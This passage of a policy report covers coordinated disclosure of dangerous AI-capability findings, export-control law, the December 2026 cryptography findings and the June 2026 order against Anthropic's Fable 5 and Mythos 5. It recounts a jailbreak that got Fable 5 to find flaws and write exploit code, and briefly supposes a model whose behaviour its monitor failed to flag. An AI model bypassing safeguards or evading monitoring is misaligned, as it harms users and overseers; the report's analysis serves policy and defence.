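A 90-day deadline suits a web browser that updates itself overnight, but not the controller. Its manufacturer might finish a fix in 60 days, but plants need months to install it, so publishing on day 90 would expose most of them. The AI developer could publish the protective steps on time and hold back the exploit until most plants have installed the fix. It would need to find out how many have done so, probably by asking the manufacturer or CISA.

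Embargoes also become harder to keep as more organizations join them. In June 2017 Project Zero told Intel and other chip companies about Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in the processors of most of the world's computers. The competing companies kept the flaws mostly secret for seven months, but they had to repair the Linux operating system in public. Programmers outside the group noticed unusual changes to its code and began to guess the reason, so the companies published six days before the planned date of January 9, 2018. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Intel had told some large customers, including Chinese companies, before it told the US government.

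### Marking who may pass a report on

Security teams use Traffic Light Protocol labels to tell recipients how far they may share a report. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the protocol. A developer could use the same labels for a dangerous-capability finding.

| Label | Who may see the information | Example from the three invented findings |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who receive it directly | The working jailbreak |
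| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organization who need to know | The kinds of laboratory work where the model helped most |
| Amber | The same people, plus the organization's clients who need to know | The name of the controller |
| Green | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public | Temporary protective steps for plants |
| Clear | Anyone | A public statement that testing found a serious flaw |

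The difference between the two Amber labels could easily cause trouble because CAISI, unlike a security company, has no clear set of clients. It could reasonably count other agencies, or the companies it advises, as clients. A developer that wants a report to stay inside CAISI should mark it Amber+Strict and list any exceptions by name.

The labels are quick to apply and people in many countries understand them, but they have no legal force. They cover whom a recipient may share the file with, but not how to store it. Even a Red label doesn't exempt a report from the Freedom of Information Act.

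### When the government wants to keep a flaw

A manufacturer has good reasons to fix a flaw in its product, but an intelligence agency may prefer to leave the flaw in place and use it to break into foreign networks. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for such use. In 2017 the White House released a charter for this previously classified process, overseen by the National Security Council (Defense Daily, *White House Releases Charter Detailing Software Vulnerability Disclosure Process*).

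An agency that learns of a flaw that is new and not publicly known submits it to the process's secretariat, which the NSA runs. The secretariat notifies the other members, which include the CIA, the Defense Department and the FBI, along with departments more concerned with protecting systems or with trade, such as Homeland Security, Treasury and Commerce. They have about a week to object to the submitting agency's recommendation. The members weigh how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much harm it could do, and how useful it would be for spying or law enforcement. They also consider how American companies and alliances would be affected if people learned that the government had known. If the members can't agree, they vote, and a member that loses can appeal. The government then either tells the manufacturer or keeps the flaw secret, and reconsiders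 each secret flaw every year.

The record is hard to judge from outside. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91 percent of the flaws that went through its review, but that figure doesn't show how long the agency used those flaws before disclosing them or how serious the other 9 percent were. The best-known failure involved EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for Microsoft Windows. The agency used it for years and told Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen it. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April, and in May criminals used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across Britain.

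*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) argues that the process favors secrecy. Michael Daniel, who ran an earlier version of the process as White House cybersecurity coordinator, argues in *After the Flood* (2026) that AI will find so many flaws that the process will have to change. The numbers support his prediction. The government reported disclosing 39 flaws through the process in the 2023 fiscal year, and a single AI model can now find thousands, which is too many for officials from ten or so agencies to debate one by one.

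The process also gives weak protection to a developer that reports to the NSA. The charter allows nondisclosure agreements with private companies that limit what the government can do with a flaw. A developer that insists on such an agreement to prevent leaks could unintentionally give officials a reason to keep the flaw from the other agencies. The process also deals only with flaws in products. If a developer reports that its model can break into well-defended networks, the members have no flaw to vote on, but the NSA has learned that the model would make a useful weapon.

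A developer can deal with both problems in its agreement with the agency. The agreement should bar officials from using the finding for attacks and allow them to share it with whoever can fix the flaw. If the NSA refuses, the developer would do better to report flaws in other companies' products to CISA, whose job is defense, and directly to the manufacturers.

### Compulsory reporting in the EU and China

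By custom, whoever finds a software vulnerability decides whether to tell a government. But the EU and China require manufacturers to make some reports.

| | EU Cyber Resilience Act | China's 2021 vulnerability rules |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Reliable evidence that an attacker is exploiting the flaw | The manufacturer learns of the flaw |
| First deadline | 24 hours | 48 hours |
| Recipient | A national incident response team and the EU cybersecurity agency, ENISA | The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |
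| Onward sharing | Response teams in other affected EU countries, with some grounds for delay | Finders may not send unpublished details abroad, except to the manufacturer |

The EU duty has applied since September 11, 2026. A manufacturer must file an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours, through a single platform that ENISA runs. The manufacturer must then send a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available.

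In October 2023, while the EU was negotiating the act, dozens of security experts objected to the reporting duty in an open letter. They warned that it would give many government bodies access to a running list of products with unpatched flaws, which hackers would try to steal and intelligence services might use. They also thought rushed reports would disrupt finders and manufacturers who were still preparing a fix. They asked lawmakers to ban offensive use of the reports and to count the reporting deadline only from when a fix was available.

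The final text gave them part of what they wanted. The team that receives a report normally passes it on without delay, but it can hold the report back on justified cybersecurity grounds for as long as strictly necessary, especially if the manufacturer asks or a coordinated disclosure is under way. In rarer cases, such as when sharing would create an imminent high risk, even ENISA at first receives only basic facts about the product and the exploit. The platform still collects valuable secrets in one place, but this is easier to defend because manufacturers must report only flaws that at least one attacker already knows. Nobody is misusing a typical dangerous-capability finding yet, so a central database of such findings would create a larger new risk.

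China's rules require a report as soon as the manufacturer knows of a flaw, usually before any fix exists. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), an Atlantic Council study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, found that the ministry shares these reports with other bodies, including a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, the intelligence service that Western governments link to many hacking campaigns. Microsoft's 2022 *Digital Defense Report* found that hackers based in China had increased their use of previously unknown flaws, and judged that the increase likely reflected the first full year of the rules.

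This evidence is circumstantial: it shows that Chinese intelligence can read the reports and that attacks rose at about the right time, but it doesn't link any particular report to an attack. The government does enforce the rules, however. In 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company privately told the Apache Software Foundation about a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used software component. The ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well.

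The rules could affect an AI developer that has never operated in China. If the maker of the water controller also sells it there, the developer's private report may trigger the 48-hour reporting deadline, and the flaw could reach Chinese intelligence long before any American plant has a fix. Before sending the exploit, the developer should ask whether the manufacturer sells the controller in China. It might first send only what the manufacturer needs to write the fix, or tell CISA early enough for plants to take protective steps.

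### A disclosure system for AI capabilities

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) adapts the disclosure of software vulnerabilities to dual-use AI capabilities, which are useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. It proposes that the US government appoint a coordinator to receive evidence of such capabilities from "finders", including AI developers, outside testers and independent researchers. Some finders would report voluntarily, and the law might require others to do so.

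The coordinator would check whether each report is credible and decide how urgent it is. It would then send the important ones to working groups of defenders, each made up of the agencies and companies that can respond to a particular kind of danger. A biology group, for example, would see the biology finding and could start improving DNA order screening or outbreak detection before the developer released the model.

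Under the proposal, employees would know whom to call, and developers would not each have to work out which of a dozen agencies could use a finding. But O'Brien and colleagues expected fear of leaks to keep some developers from reporting to a voluntary system. A report can reveal trade secrets, embarrass the company or attract regulators.

The EU experts' objection applies here too, because a coordinator that stores every report becomes an obvious target. The coordinator could store much less than O'Brien and colleagues' scheme might suggest. To choose a working group, it needs to know the kind of danger, its severity, how soon it may arrive and whom to contact at the company. The working group could then get the details directly from the developer. A thief who broke into the coordinator's files could still do harm by learning which companies had dangerous models, but would not get the transcripts.

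The government has since built something similar for software flaws. Executive Order 14409's testing framework gives developers no procedure for reporting flaws, but the order separately calls for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes Gold Eagle, an initiative that coordinates how participants identify, validate, disclose and repair flaws that AI discovers. Participation is voluntary, and the alert says companies should consider liability and confidentiality before they join.

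A June issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, complained that the order covers how to benchmark machine-found flaws but not how those flaws reach defenders. That criticism is too harsh, given the clearinghouse, but how quickly defenders receive a flaw will matter more than how many flaws the clearinghouse collects. The clearinghouse also handles only flaws that somebody can patch, so a developer with the biology or autonomy finding still has no equivalent place to send it.

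### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried a different approach in April 2026. It held back Claude Mythos Preview and let selected organizations use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. According to the May issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026), this program, Project Glasswing, included Palo Alto Networks and other large companies, plus about 40 more organizations that maintain critical software. Anthropic offered $100 million in usage credits and $4 million for open-source security.

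In ordinary disclosure, the finder withholds the details of a single flaw, but Anthropic withheld the model that finds flaws, which makes sense when the model could find a thousand more. Participants could also run the model on their own code instead of waiting for reports from Anthropic.

The model found flaws faster than developers could fix them. When Anthropic announced the program, the model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws, and more than 99 percent were still unpatched. Some open-source projects have only a few volunteers, who can't fix hundreds of flaws in 90 days. A strict deadline would make many flaws public before anyone had written a fix, while a loose one would leave Anthropic and its partners holding a large stock of usable flaws, much like the database that the EU experts feared. It makes sense to report the most dangerous flaws first and to include proposed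 fixes, which a capable model can often write.

The participants also gain a commercial advantage. A security company in the program can protect its customers from flaws its competitors don't know about. *Policy Pulse* notes that ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, raised the question of whether selective access could be an illegal restraint of trade. Published criteria for joining would help, though the short list of participants also keeps the model away from attackers.

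Releasing a model to defenders early helps more if the model is far ahead of what attackers already have. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. If that estimate is roughly right, defenders had at most seven months before other models caught up.

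### The cryptography findings of December 2026

The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found are the hardest test so far of whether companies and governments can keep an AI finding under embargo. The companies told the US government first. According to VandeHei, they had not cracked encryption by then but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

The number of people who knew about the discovery then grew slowly. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, posted that his company had received a briefing. Soghoian understands that the people who know the details have had to promise secrecy and risk losing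 access to further information if they talk.

The public learned of the discovery on December 2, sooner than even the companies had expected, according to VandeHei. That day the three US agencies issued their joint statement, and Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined Anthropic and OpenAI in supporting a faster move to post-quantum cryptography (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). On December 3 Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. He declined to name them or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer, but he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

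The warning's timing made it harder to understand, because on November 30 Anthropic had published research on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. Many people assumed that the government was warning about that paper, which would have meant that the new standards were weak. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI did not say until December 5, in a joint statement, that the secret weaknesses had nothing to do with the lattice papers. They could have prevented several days of confusion by saying so in the first announcement, which would have given attackers very little help.

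Outsiders began narrowing down the secret almost immediately. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, compared the NSA's guidance with the methods in common use and inferred that someone may have found an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Websites use these curves to agree on secret keys and prove their identity. The security writer Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that one such curve, P-256, was "broken". Prince advised people to assume that the problem affects RSA, another common method, as well as elliptic curves. Soghoian, who collected these accounts, cautions that they may or may not rest on inside knowledge. Neither the companies nor the government has confirmed any of them.

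Schneier's report and the official reassurances could both be true. Cryptographers call a method broken if someone finds an attack substantially faster than the best one known, even if nobody could carry it out. The best public attack on P-256 with an ordinary computer takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps. An attack that took 2<sup>100</sup> steps would be more than 200 million times faster and would alarm cryptographers, but it would still be impractical. The public can't tell whether the real attack is anything like this.

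The case suited an embargo better than most in one way, because the repair already existed and operators could install it without knowing the details of the flaw. NIST had published the first post-quantum standards in 2024, before the companies found the flaw. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 percent of British internet traffic. That figure probably describes protection against eavesdropping. Most websites still prove their identity with older signatures, which will take longer to replace.

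But this embargo has no end date. The companies plan to move their own systems by mid-2027, while Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030, and Whitehouse did not bring it forward. If the companies wait for everyone to finish, they may keep the details secret for years, during which another laboratory could easily find the same weaknesses. The companies should agree on a review date with the government, and publish sooner if someone else announces the attack.

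It is also unclear who should speak for the defenders. NIST sets the civilian standards, but it named no algorithms in its December 3 statement. When it expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards, it seems to have been referring to the lattice research, not the secret findings. Soghoian wants the government to brief outside cryptographers, let them talk, and make NIST its public voice in place of the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust. He worries that frightened organizations will rush their upgrades and cause outages. Briefing a few respected outsiders would probably have calmed people more than official assurances did, though it would have meant letting a few more people see the findings.

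Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses, a question only people with access to classified information can answer. Whitehouse called the discovery new, but he may not know everything the NSA knows. The companies can at least show when they found the weaknesses themselves. Each could publish a cryptographic hash of its dated report, a short string that reveals nothing about the contents but would later prove that nobody had altered the file. The hash would prove only that the report existed by the day the company published it, so each company should publish its hash as early as possible.

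### The request to pause research

Ordinary disclosure rules restrict what a finder publishes but leave the finder free to keep looking. The NSA went further by asking Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI-powered cryptography research, and the companies did so, according to two people who spoke to Reuters in a story carried by Geo News. One of them said that Anthropic had been on hold since October, and both said that Google's work nearly stopped in November. VandeHei is less certain that all the companies complied. In their December 5 statement, Anthropic and OpenAI don't mention a pause and defend this kind of testing as best practice.

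One reason for the request was that intelligence officials worried, according to VandeHei, that China could steal the work and use it to make its own progress on breaking encryption. A pause keeps the companies from producing more secrets to steal, but only better security can protect the findings they already have.

The NSA is also considering a requirement that it get a first look at any significant code-breaking result. Reuters could not determine whether the government would make this compulsory or which agency would enforce it. A first look would let the NSA warn the operators of military networks early. It would also put the agency in a position like that of China's Ministry of State Security, which can read about flaws before most defenders can. The NSA has a large defensive mission and the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to restrain it, but the government should adopt the rule only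 if it also requires the agency to tell CISA and NIST about each result within a few days.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that encryption is a special case and that officials were right to decide "who sees what when".

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser disagrees about slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports withholding details while experts assess a discovery and prepare defenses. But it argues that people can trust a cryptographic system only after it has survived determined attacks, so slowing the search for weaknesses leaves everyone relying on systems that nobody has properly tested. Nobody can assume, either, that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a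 company that sells encryption products. She therefore has a commercial interest in the field, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

Her case is strongest if foreign laboratories are close behind. Soghoian told Reuters that nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by only 90 days. If both figures are right and Chinese researchers are working on the same problems, the pause has already used up about two-thirds of the lead.

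The best reply to Goldwasser is that an American discovery of another attack on the old methods might help an adversary more than it helps defenders, who already know they should switch to the post-quantum standards. This is a fair argument for a short pause on attacking methods that the world is about to abandon. It doesn't justify stopping tests of the post-quantum standards. If those had a flaw, operators would be migrating to something unsafe, and the sooner they knew, the less work they would have to redo.

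### Findings that nobody can patch

Software disclosure depends on someone being able to fix the flaw. For the biology finding, the developer can fix the jailbreak, restrict the model or decline to release it, and a private report with a deadline works well for the jailbreak. But the underlying danger remains if another company's model has the same ability. The people who could reduce that danger work in DNA synthesis companies, hospitals, vaccine laboratories and public health agencies. None of them created the flaw or has a duty to fix it, and many would need new funding or new laws before they could do much.

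The threat to publish also doesn't work for biology findings. A finder can credibly tell a software manufacturer that the details will be published after 90 days, because users are often safer once they know about the flaw. But no responsible finder would threaten to publish a method for making a pathogen because a health ministry had missed a deadline. An official who receives such a finding can therefore ignore it without facing consequences, as manufacturers did with software flaws before researchers set deadlines.

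A receiving agency could set deadlines for decisions instead. It might have 30 days, for example, to tell the developer which defenses it plans to strengthen, who is responsible and what else it needs to know. If it missed the deadline, the report would go to a more senior official or a cleared congressional committee. This would put pressure on officials without exposing the method.

An embargo on a biological method also has no natural end, because the method stays dangerous unless a vaccine or treatment becomes widely available. But hiding the fact that a model has a dangerous capability is no longer useful once freely downloadable models have it too. The developer could then publish its overall result to help others prepare while keeping the laboratory details secret.

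The autonomy finding is closer to a software flaw, because the developer can retrain the model and repair the monitor that failed to raise an alarm. But the developer both found the flaw and made the model, so no outsider sets a deadline. Other companies may use similar monitors without knowing about the weakness. The developer should tell them privately and agree on a date for publishing what it learned, even if the transcripts stay secret. A coordinator like the one O'Brien and colleagues proposed could pass on the warning without naming the developer.

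## Export controls and foreign staff

A developer may need a federal license to warn a foreign person about a dangerous capability, whether that person is one of its own engineers, someone at another company or an official. The developer first has to work out whether export law covers the finding.

### Deciding whether a finding is controlled

Most of the rules are in the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces. They apply to goods, software and "technology". BIS defines technology as information necessary for activities such as developing, producing, using or maintaining an item. It can take any form, including a spoken remark or something a visitor sees on a screen.

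Much of a typical report falls outside this definition, because knowing that a model passed a biology test, or how often it refused dangerous requests, isn't necessary to make or use anything. A laboratory protocol or an explanation of how to write an exploit is more likely to meet it.

The developer then has to look for a link to the Commerce Control List, which names the items that can need a license, including certain pathogens, code-breaking equipment and software for delivering malicious programs. The list generally controls information about an item only if the information is "required", meaning peculiarly responsible for the feature that put the item on the list. BIS gives the example of a product that is on the list only if it runs at 400 megahertz or faster. Three production methods can get it to at most 399 megahertz. Adding two more gets it to 400 or more, so only those two are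 required technology.

By the same reasoning, general advice on rescuing a failed experiment is probably not "required" for producing a listed pathogen, because it works equally well for harmless microbes, whereas advice on a problem specific to that pathogen probably is. Most transcripts from the invented biology trial would therefore fall outside this control, but someone has to read them to be sure. The reader should be a US citizen or permanent resident, because showing a controlled transcript to a foreign reviewer could itself break the rules.

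According to BIS's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022), the cybersecurity controls cover unpublished information on how to develop an exploit, but not an unpublished working exploit. So the developer in the water-treatment example could face tighter limits on explaining the exploit to a foreign colleague than on handing it over. Military exploits may fall under stricter rules for weapons.

Technology with no link to a listed item is labeled EAR99. It usually needs no license unless it is going to an embargoed country or a blacklisted recipient, or is meant for a prohibited use such as weapons development. The autonomy transcripts would probably be EAR99 at most. In January 2025 BIS created a list entry for the weights of some advanced models, but it never enforced the entry and removed it in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)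 explains.

A developer that is still unsure can ask BIS for an opinion. The request gives another office a description of the finding, so it should state the kind of information involved and leave out the details.

### Published information and fundamental research

The regulations exclude unclassified information that is available to the public without limits on further sharing, with a few exceptions such as some encryption software. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* extends this exclusion to manuscripts that researchers send to journals, open conferences or foreign co-authors, intending to make them public. A second exclusion covers fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Both companies and universities can use it, but only if the researchers intend to publish and have not accepted restrictions for commercial or national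 security reasons.

A developer loses the research exclusion when it decides to keep a result secret. A laboratory method posted on its website would normally fall outside these regulations, but if the developer shared the method with only five trusted researchers, it might need a license for the foreigners among them. The rules therefore put a greater legal burden on the more careful company, though few developers would publish something dangerous just to avoid applying for a license.

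An embargo also removes the fundamental research exclusion while it lasts, but the result can qualify again once the restrictions end. Researchers can submit a paper for voluntary government review without losing the exclusion, provided they follow the review's outcome when they release the paper. Neither provision helps with a biological method that nobody plans to publish.

Another exclusion covers some encryption technology that people share while developing a standard for publication. It could let a company discuss improvements to a post-quantum standard with foreign cryptographers. The exclusion is a poor fit for the secret December findings because it covers technology for building encryption, with no mention of technology for breaking it.

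### When telling a colleague is an export

Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a deemed export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Discussing the material with the person or letting them see it can count as a release. Inviting officials to view a transcript on the developer's machines therefore doesn't avoid a license requirement if one of the officials is foreign.

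The rule does not apply to US permanent residents or naturalized citizens, according to BIS's *Deemed exports*. For everyone else, BIS goes by the person's most recent citizenship. In BIS's example, a release to an Indian citizen who has become British is an export to Britain, even if the person keeps Indian citizenship.

Whether the developer needs a license depends on the country and the technology. For cybersecurity items, a standing permission called License Exception ACE covers most foreign employees in the United States, but a biology team can't use it. According to eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, the exception can cover even a Chinese citizen who is not acting for the Chinese government. It excludes citizens of the most heavily embargoed countries, such as Iran and North Korea.

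### Stricter rules for military information

The State Department controls weapons and related information, called "technical data", under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

| | Export Administration Regulations | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Commerce Department | State Department |
| Main subject | Technology with civilian uses, and some military technology | Technical data about items on the US Munitions List |
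| Information covered because of its legal status | None | Classified information about defense articles, and information under a patent secrecy order |
| Main exclusions | Published information and fundamental research, including research at companies | Information in the public domain, and general principles that schools and universities commonly teach |
| Which nationality counts | The most recent citizenship or permanent residency | Every citizenship the person holds or has held, and permanent residency |

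Berkeley Lab compares the two definitions, and Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains how they treat nationality differently. A British engineer who was born a Russian citizen counts as British under the Commerce rules, but as both British and Russian under the ITAR.

Most dangerous-capability findings will probably start under the Commerce rules. Exceptions could include an exploit that a developer builds for a military customer, or a method for modifying a pathogen to cause more casualties. A finding can also change category even if its contents stay the same. If the patent office imposes a secrecy order on a new testing tool, the information the order covers becomes technical data, and a foreign engineer who helped build the tool may need State Department approval to keep discussing it.

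### The exemption for reporting software flaws

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls. In 2013 its members agreed to control tools and know-how for "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defenses to take data or change how a program runs. They were mainly worried about companies selling surveillance tools to governments, but security researchers exchange much of the same know-how when they report flaws.

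BIS proposed a strict version for the United States in 2015. Companies, academics and members of Congress warned that it would hinder defensive work, so American officials went back to the other members. In 2017 the group agreed to exempt know-how that people share to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. BIS adopted the change in a 2021 rule.

That rule, which HSF Kramer (2021) quotes, defines vulnerability disclosure as a finder communicating with people or organizations "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation" in order to resolve the flaw. The definition of incident response is similar, but covers information about an actual incident.

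The maker of the water controller clearly qualifies for the exemption, even if it is in Germany, and so does a foreign response team that coordinates the repair. The developer could explain the flaw to either without a license. It could not rely on the exemption to send the same explanation to a prospective customer as proof of what its model can do. The exemption covers know-how, but software for delivering or controlling exploits needs a license or another exception.

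The exemption fits findings about the model itself much less well, because they may not involve a specific flaw that anyone can fix. It doesn't apply to biology, although the argument for exempting biological findings is similar, since people can't prepare a defense against something they may not hear about. BIS could write a narrow biological exemption for reports to listed public health agencies and DNA synthesis companies.

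### Encrypted files and reports to governments

Email often passes through servers abroad. Under a separate provision, sending or storing unclassified technology is not an export if the file stays encrypted from sender to recipient, the encryption meets federal standards or is equally effective, and nobody else has the key. The developer also may not deliberately store the file in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

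This solves only the problem of where a file travels. Showing the decrypted file to a foreign person still releases its contents, and knowingly giving that person the key requires the same authorization as giving them the file. A developer that has found a weakness in a common encryption method should also make sure that its report isn't encrypted with that method.

Telling an American official in Washington about a finding is not an export. If the official works overseas, License Exception GOV authorizes certain exports to US agencies and their personnel. License Exception ACE also lets a developer send cybersecurity items to many friendly governments, including Britain's, though generally not to those of countries such as China and Russia. ACE does not apply if the developer knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to break into a system without the owner's permission.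 A developer should therefore ask a foreign intelligence agency how it plans to use an exploit tool before sending the tool.

A report of biological findings to the European AI Office could still need an export license. The developer should check this long before releasing the model, since the EU code sets its own deadline for the Model Report.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the government used export law to take two AI models off the market. Anthropic had released both on June 9, and they ran on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

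Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarizes press reports that a US company took concerns about this to senior officials. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later declined to confirm or deny the Journal's report and told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call".

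At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that immediately required it to get a license before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

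More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter that Sunday asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met with officials almost every day.

In a June 26 letter, Lutnick exempted some partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5, but he did not exempt anyone from the requirement for Fable 5. Formally, Anthropic's foreign engineers could again use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but they still needed a license to use Fable 5, whose safeguards the company was trying to repair.

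Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter telling Anthropic that it no longer needed a license for either model, including for deemed exports. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the Commerce Department confirmed the change. Anthropic made Fable 5 available again on July 1 and continued negotiating wider access to Mythos 5.

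By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, the withdrawal followed security commitments. Anthropic publicly promised to give government testers expanded early access to its most capable models, tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, and provide computing power for government research.

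Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, had built its platform around Fable 5. It sued the US government on June 23, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers under the export statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion dropped the case after access returned, as its lawyers confirmed in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), and no judge decided whether the order was legal.

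### How serious the finding was

The government's public case came mostly from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) relays Sacks's account that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that made a cyber weapon operable. Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused because it put its consumer product ahead of safety. In his letter, Lutnick described a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models.

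Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), released on the day of the order, gave a very different account. The company said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that a demonstration it had reviewed revealed a few minor software flaws, all already known. It argued that no developer could release a new model if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall.

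Anthropic later published more detail in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's staff then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models they tried on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company also said that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

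Anthropic had a great deal to lose, since it was preparing to go public and Fortune (2026) put its latest valuation at $965 billion. But its comparison is good evidence because anyone with the Amazon report could repeat it. If a Chinese model can do the same work, keeping Fable 5 from Chinese intelligence would do little to prevent that work.

The comparison doesn't show whether a skilled attacker could have extended the bypass to harder tasks. That was a reasonable worry because Fable 5 ran on the same model as Mythos 5. But Anthropic said the technique had exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, and the government published nothing to contradict this, so the public record favors Anthropic's position.

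### Whether the order was legal

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a license for particular exports and takes effect immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department had often sent such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but had never used one to cut off all foreigners.

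Lutnick's letter relied partly on a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The act allows the department to impose such controls by informing a single company, which supports the government's position. But the controls are meant for technologies that an interagency process has identified, and Kessler told Congress that the Anthropic order had no interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the letter did not require one. The government might be able to rely on earlier work, since Commerce listed AI as a candidate for these controls in 2018.

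It is also unclear whether an AI model is "technology" in the legal sense. Mayer Brown points out that the letter never identified an item whose development, production or use would require the models. The regulations do list "models" as a form technology can take, but the word has been there since at least 1996 and clearly did not refer to AI.

The letter also relied on a rule about exports that could end up with foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern some factual basis. But the rule applies to particular countries, including China and Russia, whereas the order also covered a Canadian lawyer and a British safety researcher. Commerce could argue that a narrower order would have been easy to evade, because a Chinese agency can open an account through someone in another country. That argument is stronger for blocking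 anonymous customers than employees Anthropic has already identified.

The biggest legal problem is that most customers use the model only over the internet. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June. In January, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought BIS lacked this power.

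Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, finds the authority plausible but thinks it depends on what the government is trying to control. Model weights fit the rules best, but customers never receive them. Some of a model's answers, such as instructions for building a hacking tool, could be controlled technology. Banning all foreign access on that basis would make sense only if Anthropic's filters failed to block those answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they did.

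The order's legal basis was therefore strongest where it restricted foreign employees who could handle the weights or source code. Rozenshtein warned that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

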